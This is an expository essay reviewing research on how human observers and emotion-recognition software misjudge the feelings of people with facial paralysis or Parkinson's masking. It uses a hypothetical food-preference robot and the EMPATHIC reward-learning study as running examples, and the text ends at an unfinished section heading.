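*Dynamic Facial Health Predicts Psychological First Impressions* (Helwig, Berry and colleagues, 2025) reports that observers rated people with more severe facial paralysis as modestly less warm and competent. About 540 visitors to a state fair watched short videos of 61 people with paralysis on one side of the face trying to smile on request. Patients who scored 50 points higher on a 100-point scale of facial function received ratings about 1.9 points higher for warmth and 1.6 points higher for competence, on scales that ran from roughly −15 to 15. These figures are adjusted for how attractive the raters found each patient. Paralysis also lowers attractiveness ratings, so its full effect is probably larger.

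*Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* cites evidence that people attribute negative emotions even to a smiling person with facial palsy. Bogart writes in The Conversation that people with facial paralysis told her team that strangers had assumed they were unfriendly, unhappy or intellectually disabled.

### Why the face still counts when the voice is lively

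Compensatory expression is the use of voice, gesture, posture and words to convey what the face does not. Bogart reports that strangers rated people who used it a lot as happier and more sociable than people who used it less, however severe their paralysis. In *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions*, Michael, Bogart and colleagues (2015) add that observers in the 2014 experiment judged emotions better when they had access to more channels of expression.

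The researchers concluded that observers perceived happiness, and possibly sadness, "holistically", which means that they formed one impression from all the channels together. They did not go by the face alone, but they did not set it aside either. The comparison of two hypotheses from the start of the report shows why this leaves a gap. If the cues are independent once we know what the person feels, each one multiplies the odds:

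P(likes | all cues) / P(dislikes | all cues) = R(face) × R(voice) × R(body) × P(likes) / P(dislikes)

R is how many times more probable a cue is if the person likes the food than if they dislike it. Suppose an enthusiastic voice has an R of 6 and the body gives no information. A completely paralysed face has an R of 1, so the odds that the person likes the food should rise sixfold. An observer used to mobile faces might give the still face an R of one third, and the odds would then only double. If the voice were less enthusiastic, with an R of 2, this observer would conclude that the person probably dislikes the food.

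This simple model fits the main results. A livelier voice helps at every level of severity, but it doesn't correct the observer's mistake about the face. The model can also explain why observers underestimated sadness, since someone who expects sad people to look sad will count a still face as evidence against sadness. But it assumes that one cue doesn't change how the observer interprets another. If a still face makes a laugh sound sarcastic, the observer will misjudge the voice too, and multiplying separate cues will not describe the observer's judgment.

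### Paralysis from birth and paralysis acquired later

In a 2012 study, Bogart and colleagues recorded interviews with 27 people who had various kinds of facial paralysis. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses rated how expressive the participants' voices and bodies were. People born with paralysis used significantly more compensatory expression than people who acquired it later. They used more emotion words, varied their tone more, and laughed, gestured and moved their heads and bodies more. They were also louder and more talkative.

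Bogart suggests that people born with facial paralysis may adapt better than people who acquire it because they learned to communicate with it from the start. According to an Oregon State University press release about a later comparison of the two groups, she thinks people born with paralysis learn "at a time of great cognitive flexibility", whereas people who acquire it may feel a loss or a change of identity. She adds that people who have lived with acquired paralysis for a long time may also adapt well.

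An observer therefore needs to know how long someone has had facial paralysis, as well as how far their face can move. Consider two dinner guests with equally still faces, one with Moebius syndrome and the other with Bell's palsy that began last week. Both say "that's nice" in a flat voice. The guest with Moebius syndrome may have spent decades using their voice to show pleasure, so the flat tone is some evidence that they are not impressed. The guest with Bell's palsy may have always relied on a smile to show sincerity and not yet have learned another way, so their flat tone is weaker evidence.

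However, the 2012 study measured how much people expressed, not how clearly their expression differed from one feeling to another. If someone talks loudly and gestures a lot about everything, their gestures over a curry reveal little unless they gesture less over food they dislike. A robot would have to compare a user's voice and movements with how that user usually behaves, because comparing them with other people's could lead it to mistake a habit of speaking loudly for delight. The study's 27 participants were also too few and too varied to show how much of the difference was due to the age at which paralysis began.

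### Clinicians and Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease often causes facial masking, a loss of spontaneous facial movement. According to *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*, people with masking feel emotions as strongly as before. The review describes an experiment in which participants received a surprise gift. Of the patients with Parkinson's disease, 73% smiled, compared with 84% of healthy participants. Only 36% of the patients produced a smile that reached the eyes. If the gift pleased all the patients, an observer who counted only such smiles would have missed nearly two-thirds of them.

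Tickle-Degnen and Lyons (2004), in *Practitioners' impressions of patients with Parkinson's disease*, explain why doctors and therapists find it difficult to allow for a patient's reduced facial movement. In everyday life people learn, correctly, that expressive behaviour reveals character, and they keep judging by it when they meet someone whose expression reveals much less. Bogart reports that even the clinicians in this study with expertise in facial movement disorders formed negative impressions of people whose faces moved little.

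WYSO's *Doctors May Misread Expressions When Seeing A Parkinson's Patient* (2011) describes a later study by Tickle-Degnen, in which 284 American and Taiwanese health practitioners watched interviews with 24 patients from the same two countries. Half the videos showed patients with moderate masking and half showed patients with almost none. Practitioners in both countries were more likely to judge those with moderate masking to be depressed or less sociable. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson’s disease* cites several studies with similar results, and notes that observers form these impressions whatever the patients are really like.

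Facial masking lowered practitioners' ratings of sociability more for American patients than for Taiwanese ones, apparently because practitioners expected Americans to be more expressive and so judged them more harshly for a still face. Stereotypes about women also influenced the judgments.

The bias has more serious consequences in a clinic than in social settings. Bogart warns that it could distort clinicians' judgments of depression and pain. It could also change how patients behave. *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 review, cites research in which people with the condition hid their symptoms or avoided company because they expected others to judge them badly. If someone declined invitations for this reason, a preference learner could infer that they disliked company, and their choices would seem to confirm its mistaken inference from their face.

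Parkinson's disease also makes the usual advice to attend to the voice and body less useful. Tickle-Degnen and Lyons describe the "expressive mask" as a reduction in bodily and vocal expression as well as facial expression. Someone with Moebius syndrome may have a lively voice that an observer can learn to listen to, but a person with Parkinson's disease may speak quietly and move little however much they are enjoying themselves. An observer who takes a flat voice as evidence of how the person feels will repeat the mistake of judging by the face, so the person's words may be the only good evidence left.

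### Training the observers

In 2015, Bogart and Tickle-Degnen tested a brief training for observers. They randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the training or to an untrained group. In both versions, participants learned what facial paralysis is like and were told to base their impressions on the body and voice. In one version, they were also told whether their judgments were correct. Participants then watched short videos of people with facial paralysis.

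Participants who had read the educational material rated the people in the videos as more sociable than untrained participants did, according to Oregon State University. The feedback made no significant difference. The researchers describe the result as a reduction in bias, which is different from greater accuracy. An observer who rates everyone two points higher after training may be right on average but still unable to tell a sociable person from a shy one. A robot that corrected itself in this way would stop underestimating how much its user likes food in general but would not learn whether they prefer the curry or the stew.

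A later experiment tested accuracy directly, with disappointing results. In *Web-based sensitivity training for interacting with facial paralysis*, Zhang, Bogart and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 466 online participants. The trained group was advised not to rely on the face, imagined going on a date without being able to use facial expressions, and practised naming emotions from pictures of body postures. The comparison group read only medical information, imagined using facial expressions on a date, and practised with pictures of faces.

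Everyone then watched six clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a man and a woman with Moebius syndrome described events that had made them happy, sad or angry. Participants chose one of six emotions for each clip and rated its intensity.

The training led participants to report relying less on the face (by 0.44 standard deviations) and more on the body (by 0.30). But trained participants were no more accurate overall than untrained ones (the untrained group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, p = 0.343), and they were significantly worse at recognising sadness (by 0.25 standard deviations, p = 0.009). The two groups were about equally accurate for happiness and anger.

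One possible explanation is that the training directed attention to the wrong cues. Trained participants did not pay more attention to the speakers' words, and their increased attention to the voice was just short of statistically significant. The speakers were describing real events, so their words probably revealed more than their posture did. The training pictures also showed an actress without facial paralysis posing each emotion with her body, which may have been poor preparation for watching someone sit and talk.

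Trained participants rated the emotions as more intense (by 0.32 standard deviations). This is probably a change in the right direction, since observers in the 2014 experiment underestimated the emotions of people with severe paralysis. But the increase was about as large when participants chose the wrong emotion as when they chose the right one. A trained observer who mistakes sadness for anger may therefore see strong anger where an untrained observer would see mild anger. Zhang and colleagues compared the training with exercises that encouraged people to use the face, so some of the difference may come from the comparison group doing worse than people with no preparation would have.

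### Training people with Moebius syndrome

In the other approach, people with paralysis change how they communicate. Michael and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Denmark for five teenagers with Moebius syndrome, aged 14 to 19. The teenagers discussed how people use voice, gesture and posture, and played charades, expressing emotions without naming them. They also acted out difficult social situations and prepared quick ways to explain their condition to strangers.

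Each teenager had three conversations with peers before the workshop and three afterwards. In each one, the pair told each other about enjoyable recent experiences. The teenagers had new partners after the workshop, so the partners could not have become more comfortable by getting used to Moebius syndrome. Five coders watched the videos without sound and rated how much the two people seemed to like each other. Both speakers also reported how much rapport they had felt.

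| Measure | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport, rated by coders (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Rapport, reported by teenagers with Moebius syndrome (1 to 6) | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Rapport, reported by their partners (1 to 6) | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gestures by teenagers with Moebius syndrome (1 to 5) | 1.93 | 2.55 |
| Gestures by their partners (1 to 5) | 1.72 | 2.32 |

The coders saw more rapport after the workshop (p = 0.001), but the people in the conversations did not report feeling more. Michael and colleagues suggest that politeness may have kept the earlier self-reports high. That is possible, but the partners' average fell slightly, which we would not expect if they were enjoying the conversations more. Questionnaires on the teenagers' social skills and social anxiety also showed no significant change immediately or six months later.

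The workshop may not have caused the increase in gestures either. The partners, who had no training, increased their gestures almost as much as the teenagers did. People tend to become livelier around a lively companion, so the training could have affected both groups. But the second group of partners may have been more outgoing, or everyone may have been more relaxed on the second day. Michael and colleagues had no control group, because so few teenagers in Denmark have Moebius syndrome, and they call the study exploratory. The paper's figures conflict on whether the teenagers gestured more or less than their partners, although gestures increased in both groups.

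More rapport would not necessarily mean better understanding. Nobody tested whether the partners judged the teenagers' feelings more accurately, and the coders could not hear the voices that the workshop had encouraged the teenagers to use.

Training observers and teaching compensatory expression also place the burden on different people. Zhang and colleagues' training took observers roughly half an hour, including the tests, and required no change from the people with Moebius syndrome. But it only helps with observers who have taken it, and most strangers have not. A person who learns compensatory expression can use it with everyone they meet, but must make a constant effort to correct other people's mistake. Bogart reports that people with facial paralysis most often asked for greater public awareness, because explaining their condition at every new meeting would be awkward and burdensome.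 Designers can do this work once for a household robot, so there is little reason to ask the user to gesture more.

### Does a still face change the feeling?

*Abnormal Emotional Processing and Emotional Experience* describes the facial feedback hypothesis, according to which making an expression strengthens an emotion and suppressing the expression weakens it. If this is right, someone who has never been able to smile might enjoy the curry less intensely, and observers who judge them to be less happy would be partly right. So far we have assumed that people with paralysed faces feel as much as anyone else.

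Two studies involving researchers at the University of Parma looked for signs of this in children with Moebius syndrome. They measured facial temperature with a thermal camera, because emotional arousal changes blood flow to the skin. In *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy*, Nicolini, Manini and colleagues (2019) showed happy, sad and frightening cartoons to nine children with the syndrome and 15 without it, and measured the temperature at the tip of the nose.

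The planned comparison found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.432). The researchers then compared the size of the change in each child's nose temperature, regardless of whether the nose had warmed or cooled. The change averaged 0.15 degrees in children with Moebius syndrome and 0.26 degrees in the others (p = 0.041). Comparing size makes sense because warming in some children can cancel out cooling in others. But the researchers seem to have chosen this measure after seeing a pattern in the results, so a p-value this close to the threshold is weak evidence.

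In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, De Stefani, Ardizzi and colleagues (2019) showed 13 children with the syndrome and 16 without it videos of faces forming different expressions. Compared with watching neutral faces, the children with Moebius syndrome cooled by an average of 0.077 degrees and the others warmed by 0.051 degrees (p = 0.024). The average change was therefore slightly larger in the children with Moebius syndrome and in the opposite direction, although the researchers call it a reduced response. They note that cooling often accompanies stress. The two studies therefore don't show the same effect.

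The p-value in the second study is also probably too low, because its degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated each child's four readings as though they came from four different children. A separate measure, based on how heart rate varies with breathing, was lower at rest in the children with Moebius syndrome (p = 0.024), but the groups did not differ significantly in how much it changed when they watched the faces (p = 0.614). A difference at rest is weak evidence of how strongly someone reacts to an event.

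Neither study shows that the children felt less. Nicolini and colleagues asked the children about their feelings, but most did not answer. De Stefani and colleagues used pictures of other people's faces, which are a poor substitute for something a child enjoys. Moving muscles also produce heat, so a paralysed face might change temperature differently even if the emotion was the same.

Studies of how people with Moebius syndrome recognise emotion in others test a related idea, that we understand a facial expression partly by copying it. Nicolini and colleagues found that children with the syndrome identified an average of 2.6 of five drawn expressions, compared with 4.8 for children without it, who were about a year older on average. The gap was much smaller in De Stefani and colleagues' slightly older groups (92% against 97%).

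Adults with Moebius syndrome mostly recognise facial expressions well. In a study by Bogart and David Matsumoto, cited by Michael and colleagues, 37 adults with the syndrome were about as accurate as 37 adults without it. *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* describes an earlier study of three people with the syndrome. None had difficulty with basic expressions, but one had clear difficulty with ambiguous ones and another was borderline. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, eight of 11 people with the syndrome did worse than a highly educated comparison group in at least one of five demanding experiments, while the other three did well in all five. Those three results suggest that people can recognise expressions efficiently without being able to make them, although making them may still help.

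In *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026) found that 15 people with Moebius syndrome recognised facial expressions, on average, as accurately as matched controls. But those who could move their faces more were better at recognising both clear expressions (a correlation of 0.62) and ambiguous ones (0.64). Among 19 people with acquired paralysis, the correlation was 0.60 for ambiguous expressions and a non-significant 0.41 for clear ones. Sessa and colleagues conclude that moving one's face early in life helps a person learn what clear expressions look like. That may be right, but in groups this small, the difference between 0.62 and 0.41 could easily be due to chance.

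Recognising a smile is different from feeling pleased, so these results don't show whether paralysis weakens emotion. More direct evidence gives little reason to think it does. People with severe paralysis in the 2014 experiment seem to have felt more than those with mild paralysis, and people with Parkinson's disease still feel emotions their faces do not show. Even if paralysis did weaken feelings somewhat, it would probably do so for every dish, so the person would still prefer the curry to the stew. Researchers could test this by asking adults with and without Moebius syndrome to rate how much they enjoy the same meals.

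## Emotion-recognition software applied to paralysed faces

The dinner robot's designers would probably buy a program that turns video of the user's face into emotion scores rather than write their own. Developers have mostly trained such programs on people whose faces move normally. Surgeons have also tried them on patients with facial paralysis (often called facial palsy), and their results show how the programs score a face when much of it cannot move.

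### From video to emotion scores

*Dynamics of autonomic nervous system responses and facial expressions to odors* describes an early version of FaceReader, a commercial program. This version finds the face in a picture and locates 491 key points on it, called landmarks. A neural network trained on nearly 2,000 hand-labelled images then scores each frame for six emotions and a neutral state. Current programs also estimate how strongly particular muscles are moving. Müller, Pfister and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment*, explain that FaceReader and a rival program, Affdex, infer emotions from combinations of these movements. Happiness, for example, is a raised cheek together with a raised corner of the mouth.

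Emotion-recognition software can make errors at every stage when a face is unusual, starting with detecting the face. Gurkan and Suchow (2021), in *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, tested nine detectors on 1,000 photographs of people with distinctive appearances. Human annotators marked the face correctly 95% of the time, compared with 34% for Viola-Jones, an older but widely used detector. But only 325 of the photographs showed people with genetic disorders or severe injuries. The others showed cultural groups, fashions and body modifications, so the overall figure is weak evidence about facial difference in particular.

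If the program does find the face, it may misplace the landmarks. *FaceKit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for studying rare diseases from photographs, warns that detectors trained on typical faces may place landmarks where a typical face would have them. A drooping corner of the mouth might then be marked higher than it is, which would affect every later measurement. This problem seems fairly easy to reduce. Guarin and colleagues, in *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (2019), significantly improved a landmark detector by retraining it on fewer than 1,600 annotated photographs of patients.

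Accurate facial landmarks don't help if the muscles no longer reflect what the person feels. A paralysed cheek won't rise even when the person is enjoying a curry. Damaged nerves can also regrow along the wrong paths and cause synkinesis, in which one movement involuntarily triggers another. Parra-Dominguez, Sanchez-Yanez and Garcia-Capulin (2022), in *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, noticed that when some patients shut their eyes hard, a corner of the mouth rose in what looked like a smile. A robot might therefore record delight when its user screws up their eyes at the smoke from a hot pan.

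In the last stage, the program can mistake the shape of a resting face for an emotion. HealthExec's *Facial recognition AI measures success of browlifts* reports that the surgeon Thanapoom Boonipat and colleagues ran expression-recognition software on 52 people before and after cosmetic browlifts. The "angry" reading for their resting faces fell from 13.06% to 5.42%, and the "happy" reading rose from 1.68% to 9.35%. These people were not paralysed, but facial palsy can also make a brow droop. With this kind of error, the program would read the user as slightly annoyed by every dish, so the error would do less harm if the robot compared meals than if it judged each one separately.

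### What a "happy" score measures

Boonipat and colleagues had also used FaceReader to assess an operation that restores a smile. Surgeons transplant a thigh muscle into the paralysed cheek and connect it, through a nerve graft, to the working facial nerve on the other side of the face. Elsherbini, Perlmutter and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy*, report that Boonipat's team analysed videos of 15 patients before and after the operation, and of eight healthy controls. The table shows the share of the software's reading that went to each emotion when people posed a smile.

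| Reading during a posed smile | Patients before surgery | Patients after surgery | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 13% | 42% | 53% |
| Neutral | 57% | 37% | not reported |
| Sad | 15% | 9% | not reported |

The changes in the happy and neutral readings were statistically significant, but the change in the sad reading was not (p = 0.092).

Surgeons have good reasons to treat the software's happiness score as a measure of recovery. Patients want a smile that other people will recognise, and Müller, Pfister and colleagues suggest that emotion software can replace panels of lay judges, which are expensive and raise privacy concerns. By this measure, the operation closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between patients and controls. In a study of 63 patients by Kollar and colleagues, also reviewed by Elsherbini and colleagues, FaceReader's happiness scores correlated at 0.80 with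 clinicians' grades. If the aim is to measure how a smile looks, a low score before surgery is correct.

For a preference learner, the same low score is a mistake. The patients were trying to smile in both sets of videos, yet before surgery the software's neutral reading was more than four times its happy reading. If the robot treated the happy reading as a measure of enjoyment, it would conclude that surgery had made its user enjoy the same curry three times as much. Replacing lay judges with software doesn't solve this, because a program that imitates them well will also underestimate the happiness of people with still faces.

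These patients were smiling on request, so the study shows that the software misread what they were trying to express, not what they felt. Dusseldorp and colleagues came closer to testing real reactions in *Automated Spontaneity Assessment after Smile Reanimation* (2022). They showed humorous videos to nine healthy people and 39 patients who had already had a muscle transplant, and used Affdex to score their spontaneous smiles. The median healthy person scored 100% for joy and 0% for negative emotion. Patients whose new muscle was connected to the facial nerve on the other side scored 82% and 0%. But patients whose muscle was connected only to a nerve that normally controls chewing scored 0% for joy and 48% for negative emotion.

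A reaction-reading system would infer that the last group disliked the videos. Some of them may have been less amused, since the scores don't measure what anyone felt, and the researchers compared existing cases instead of assigning patients to operations at random. But it seems unlikely that the choice of nerve would change someone's sense of humour. A more plausible explanation is that a muscle that takes its signals from a chewing nerve may not move when the person is amused.

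### More symmetrical but no "happier"

The software can also miss an improvement that matters to patients. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients* (Müller, Zeier and colleagues, December 2025) reports on 11 people whose facial muscles had become overactive after palsy. Doctors injected botulinum toxin to weaken these muscles. Three weeks later, the patients' faces moved more symmetrically, and they reported better social well-being (p = 0.004) and more satisfaction with their appearance (p = 0.035). None of FaceReader's emotion scores, including happiness (p = 0.465), changed significantly.

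Müller, Zeier and colleagues suggest that the toxin made the patients' expressions more balanced but also reduced the muscle activity from which FaceReader calculates emotion. With 11 patients and no control group, the study could easily have missed a change in the scores. Social well-being over several weeks also differs from emotion during a short video, so the two measures need not agree. But the explanation fits how the software works, and it implies that a face that moves less can score lower without any change in feeling.

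Some reports don't clearly distinguish facial expression from emotion. Collins (2024) writes that patients "express significantly more happiness" after surgeons remove a facial muscle. The muscle pulls down the corner of the mouth, so removing it should make a face look happier even if the patient's mood stays the same.

Researchers have done little to check emotion-recognition scores in people with facial palsy. Müller, Pfister and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of software used to assess treatments, all retrospective. Most measured symmetry, and only four used FaceReader. Studies that tried to validate the software compared patients with healthy people or compared the scores with other outcome measures, and neither comparison shows what a patient felt while on camera. The review recommends filming patients with neutral and happy expressions, the ones researchers have validated. Inferring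 what people value also requires recognising what they dislike, and there is no comparable validation for disgust. Elsherbini and colleagues, who reviewed 13 studies in 2026, also found mainly small, retrospective studies at single hospitals.

### Retraining on patients' faces

An obvious remedy is to train the software on people with facial palsy. Xu, Yan and colleagues collected images of 45 patients showing six basic emotions and compared three ways of training a neural network (*A novel facial emotion recognition method for stress inference*, 2022).

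| Training images | Accuracy on patients' faces |
|---|---|
| Healthy people only | 23.89% |
| Patients only | 46.95% |
| Healthy people, then patients | 66.58% |

The network trained only on healthy people's faces did little better than guessing (about 17%). Adding patients' images to the training nearly tripled its accuracy, so their faces must have contained much information that the original network could not use. Training on both groups was also almost 20 percentage points more accurate than training on patients' images alone. Patients' expressions therefore seem to have much in common with other people's, even though training on healthy faces alone is not enough to recognise them.

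The retrained network still got a third of the answers wrong. Parra-Dominguez and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 72.22% for patients with mild palsy to 65.83% for moderate and 61.67% for severe palsy. It was particularly poor at distinguishing between disgust, anger and fear. When Xu and colleagues counted only whether it recognised a negative emotion related to stress, accuracy rose to 85.97%. This result is encouraging for a preference learner, but the task was also easier because there were fewer possible answers.

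Retraining the software cannot help when a face is completely still, because the face then shows no information to recover. Xu and colleagues studied paralysis on one side of the face, which leaves the other side free to move. Patients with the same degree of palsy may also express the same emotion differently. Fitting the software to each user, as Ellenberg and Krug (2025) propose in *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking*, might help with this.

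Parra-Dominguez and colleagues seem to have got better results by classifying facial movements instead of emotions. They used photographs of 10 healthy people and 50 patients resting, raising their eyebrows, closing their eyes, puckering their lips, or smiling with their mouth open or closed. A classifier trained on healthy people was 90.71% accurate for healthy people and 58.96% accurate for patients. One trained on patients was 90.25% accurate for patients, which suggests that retraining removed almost all of the deficit.

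It probably removed less than that. To get enough data, the researchers made six rotated copies of every photograph, but their software then corrected for head tilt, which would leave the copies almost identical. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could score well by recognising pictures it had been trained on, which would inflate both of the figures above 90%. The 58.96% would not be inflated in this way, because that classifier had not been trained on any of the patients. Some of the drop may therefore be due to unfamiliar people rather than palsy.

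The classifier trained on patients recognised 97% of open-mouthed smiles but only 84% of closed-mouthed ones, which it sometimes misclassified as neutral faces. People tend to keep their mouths shut while eating, so the robot would mostly have to recognise closed-mouthed smiles.

### When the software finds no face

If the software fails to find a face, the robot receives no score and can detect that it has learned nothing from the meal. A score of 57% neutral from a misread face, however, gives no indication of an error. If the designers record a missing face as neutral, the robot can't detect that failure either.

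The best evidence of how often this happens in daily life is a small survey. *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024), by the campaign group Face Equality International, analyses 60 responses from people with burns, birthmarks, Moebius syndrome and many other conditions. Among those who had tried each technology, automatic passport gates had never worked for 12% and had always worked for 27%. Apps that check a customer's face, such as banking apps, had never worked for 14% and had always worked for 21%. Of those who had uploaded pictures or videos of their face to social media, 32% had difficulties. One person who tried filters that respond to emotion reported messages that "no face is recognized or that no expression is recognized".

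These percentages don't show how common such failures are among people with facial differences. Face Equality International recruited through social media and partner organisations, and people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to respond. The survey had no comparison group, and passport gates also reject people without facial differences. Most of the questions were about identity checks, which can fail after the software has found the face, and respondents often could not tell what had gone wrong.

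Problems may have been more common among people whose condition affects how their face moves, possibly because some systems ask users to blink or make another movement to prove that they are not a photograph. Face Equality International considers its data insufficient to tell whether problems were more common in this group.

One respondent found it harder to get a photo app to group pictures of them smiling than pictures of them with a neutral face. If the dinner robot had a similar fault and lost track of its user's face mainly when they smiled, it would discard the best evidence that they liked the food and keep the frames in which they looked indifferent.

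### The 2019 predictions and current models

In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) predicted that emotion software might misread autistic people and people whose faces move less because of a stroke, Parkinson's disease or Bell's palsy. They also expected face analysis to work poorly for people with conditions such as cleft lip. They presented these as hypotheses and called for tests and shared datasets. Three years later, Xu and colleagues' results confirmed the prediction for facial palsy, at least for a network trained only on healthy people. Guo and colleagues also warned that adding people with disabilities to the training data might not be enough, because software can treat a small group as outliers.

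There is much less evidence about multimodal models, general-purpose systems that handle both pictures and text. In *MMDS* (2024), Ren, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models could detect facial palsy, using photographs of 50 patients and 150 people without it. Their own specialised model was about 93% accurate, and OpenAI's GPT-4o about 63%. Answering "no palsy" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4o is now out of date, and the test covered diagnosis rather than emotion recognition. Ren and colleagues tested their own model's emotion recognition on a separate, standard set of faces, so those results don't show how well it recognises emotion on a paralysed face.

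Newer models are much better at rating emotion in ordinary-looking faces. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they can exceed the agreement among human experts, depending on how researchers extract the models' ratings. The test used 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. Because the portraits didn't show real people, the models' ratings could be compared only with the experts' impressions, not with what anyone felt. There seem to be no published tests of how well current models judge what people with paralysed faces feel.

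A multimodal model has an advantage over FaceReader because the user can tell it about their paralysis. But this might introduce another error. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, prompted 15 models to describe pictures of people, with and without mentioning disability. When the prompt mentioned disability, the descriptions were more negative and included more speculation about things the picture did not show. A robot built on such a model might stop interpreting its user's still face as dislike of the curry, but instead infer from their paralysis that they are unhappy.

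## EMPATHIC: a system that learns rewards from faces

FaceReader can score a face for happiness, but the dinner robot's designers would still have to decide what to infer from that score about the curry. EMPATHIC skips the emotion and uses a reaction mapping, a trained function that converts recorded reactions into estimates of reward. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built it at the University of Texas at Austin with the engineering company Bosch, and describe it in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The software is now six years old, but the experiment is still the clearest worked example of reading reactions, because the researchers had good reason to think they knew what their participants wanted.

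Cui and colleagues define a problem in which an agent (a robot or a program) has to earn rewards that exist only in a person's mind, and its main evidence is how the person reacts. A function, Ξ, gives the probability of each reaction, given what the agent has done and what the person wants. Ξ is an expression model, though the paper uses a different term. The definition lets Ξ differ from person to person, but they trained a single reaction mapping for everyone.

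### Paying people to want something

Training a reaction mapping requires knowing whether people liked what they were reacting to. Cui and colleagues therefore gave participants a financial stake in what they watched, which was a simulated taxi driving around an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and won or lost chips according to its score. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card.

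The researchers made the taxi switch at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, hoping that sudden changes of plan would provoke more reactions. Participants also chose their own taxi, which affected only its appearance but may have made them care more about it. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that the recordings would train a system, so they had little reason to perform for it.

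Seventeen people watched the taxi. Fourteen of them also watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else.

### From a face to a reward

A program called OpenFace measured facial movements, such as a raised cheek or a lowered brow, and the position of the head. Further processing extracted the rhythm of nods and head shakes. A neural network used the measurements from a short period after each event to estimate the probability that the taxi had just earned +6, −1 or −5.

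Cui and colleagues gave the network no information about what the taxi was doing, so that the same mapping could work for other tasks. The network therefore could not use the situation, which is the evidence human observers rely on most.

In the second stage, an agent uses the network to find out what a new person wants. There are six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and the agent starts by treating these "rankings" as equally likely. It then updates them after each event:

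P(ranking | reactions) ∝ P(ranking) × P(r₁ | x₁) × P(r₂ | x₂) × …

Here x₁ is the person's reaction to the first event, and r₁ is the reward that the ranking assigns to the object involved. P(r₁ | x₁) is the network's estimate of how likely that reward is, given the reaction. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and the network gives −5 a probability of 50%, −1 a probability of 30% and +6 a probability of 20%. The agent multiplies the probabilities of the two rankings in which roadblocks cost $5 by 0.5, and those of the two in which they earn $6 by 0.2. It then drives to earn the most under the most probable ranking, and the next reaction updates the probabilities.

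The network infers rewards from facial expressions, whereas an expression model predicts expressions from feelings. The network still relies on the same kind of assumption about how people show emotion, because it learned from how often 17 people made each expression after each reward.

### What the faces revealed

Before relying on a network, six of the authors tried the task themselves. Each watched a recording of every participant next to a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the objects from best to worst for that participant. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guesses.

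The six authors scored 0.569, 0.294, 0.255, 0.216, 0.098 and −0.176, an average of 0.209. On average, they put about 60% of pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the best scorer, at about 78%, did clearly better than chance (p = 0.004). The faces therefore contained useful information, but most of the authors could make little use of it.

The network also did better than chance on recordings held back from training (p = 0.0024), though it had already learned from other recordings of the same 17 people. It still did badly with some participants, mostly those whom the researchers had also found hard to read. This suggests that the difficulty lay in what these people's faces showed, and that a better network might not have helped much.

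Cui and colleagues report the participants' age, gender and experience with AI, but not whether any had autism, alexithymia or facial paralysis. About one person in ten has high alexithymia, so one or two of the 17 participants may have had it. The rest probably expressed emotion typically, though some of them may also have been hard to read.

Smiles made up a large share of the gestures that two of the authors marked in the recordings, but they were a poor guide to reward because they had no strong association with either good or bad events. Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems treated every smile as approval, as the dinner robot does, but add that their result may be specific to their experiment. A taxi that keeps crashing can be funny even when it loses money, while a bad curry is less likely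 to amuse people.

### Tests with new people and a new task

Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, the most probable rankings at the end led to the best driving. If these were the two rankings that put passengers first, guessing would pick one of them in about three sessions out of ten. The taxi became confident of such rankings in only three sessions.

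Because of COVID-19, the researchers ran this test in their own homes, with friends as unpaid participants. Without payment, the friends had less reason to care how the taxi did, and Cui and colleagues suspect that this made the results worse. But people may also react more openly among friends than among strangers.

The researchers used the network to score how positive people's faces looked during eight different robot arm movements. They averaged the scores across participants and ranked the movements by them. Comparing this ranking with the movements' actual rewards gave a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034), a good result for a network trained only on reactions to the taxi. But averaging lets clear reactions from some people make up for confusing ones from others, which isn't possible for a household robot with only one user.

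Cui and colleagues also tested whether the agent could overcome wrong starting beliefs. It eventually found the correct ranking from four of the six sets they tried. The hardest to correct was a 90% belief in the ranking that swapped roadblocks and parked cars. We would expect this if reactions carry little information about the size of a loss, since participants' gestures after losing $1 looked much like their gestures after losing $5.

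### Whom would EMPATHIC misread?

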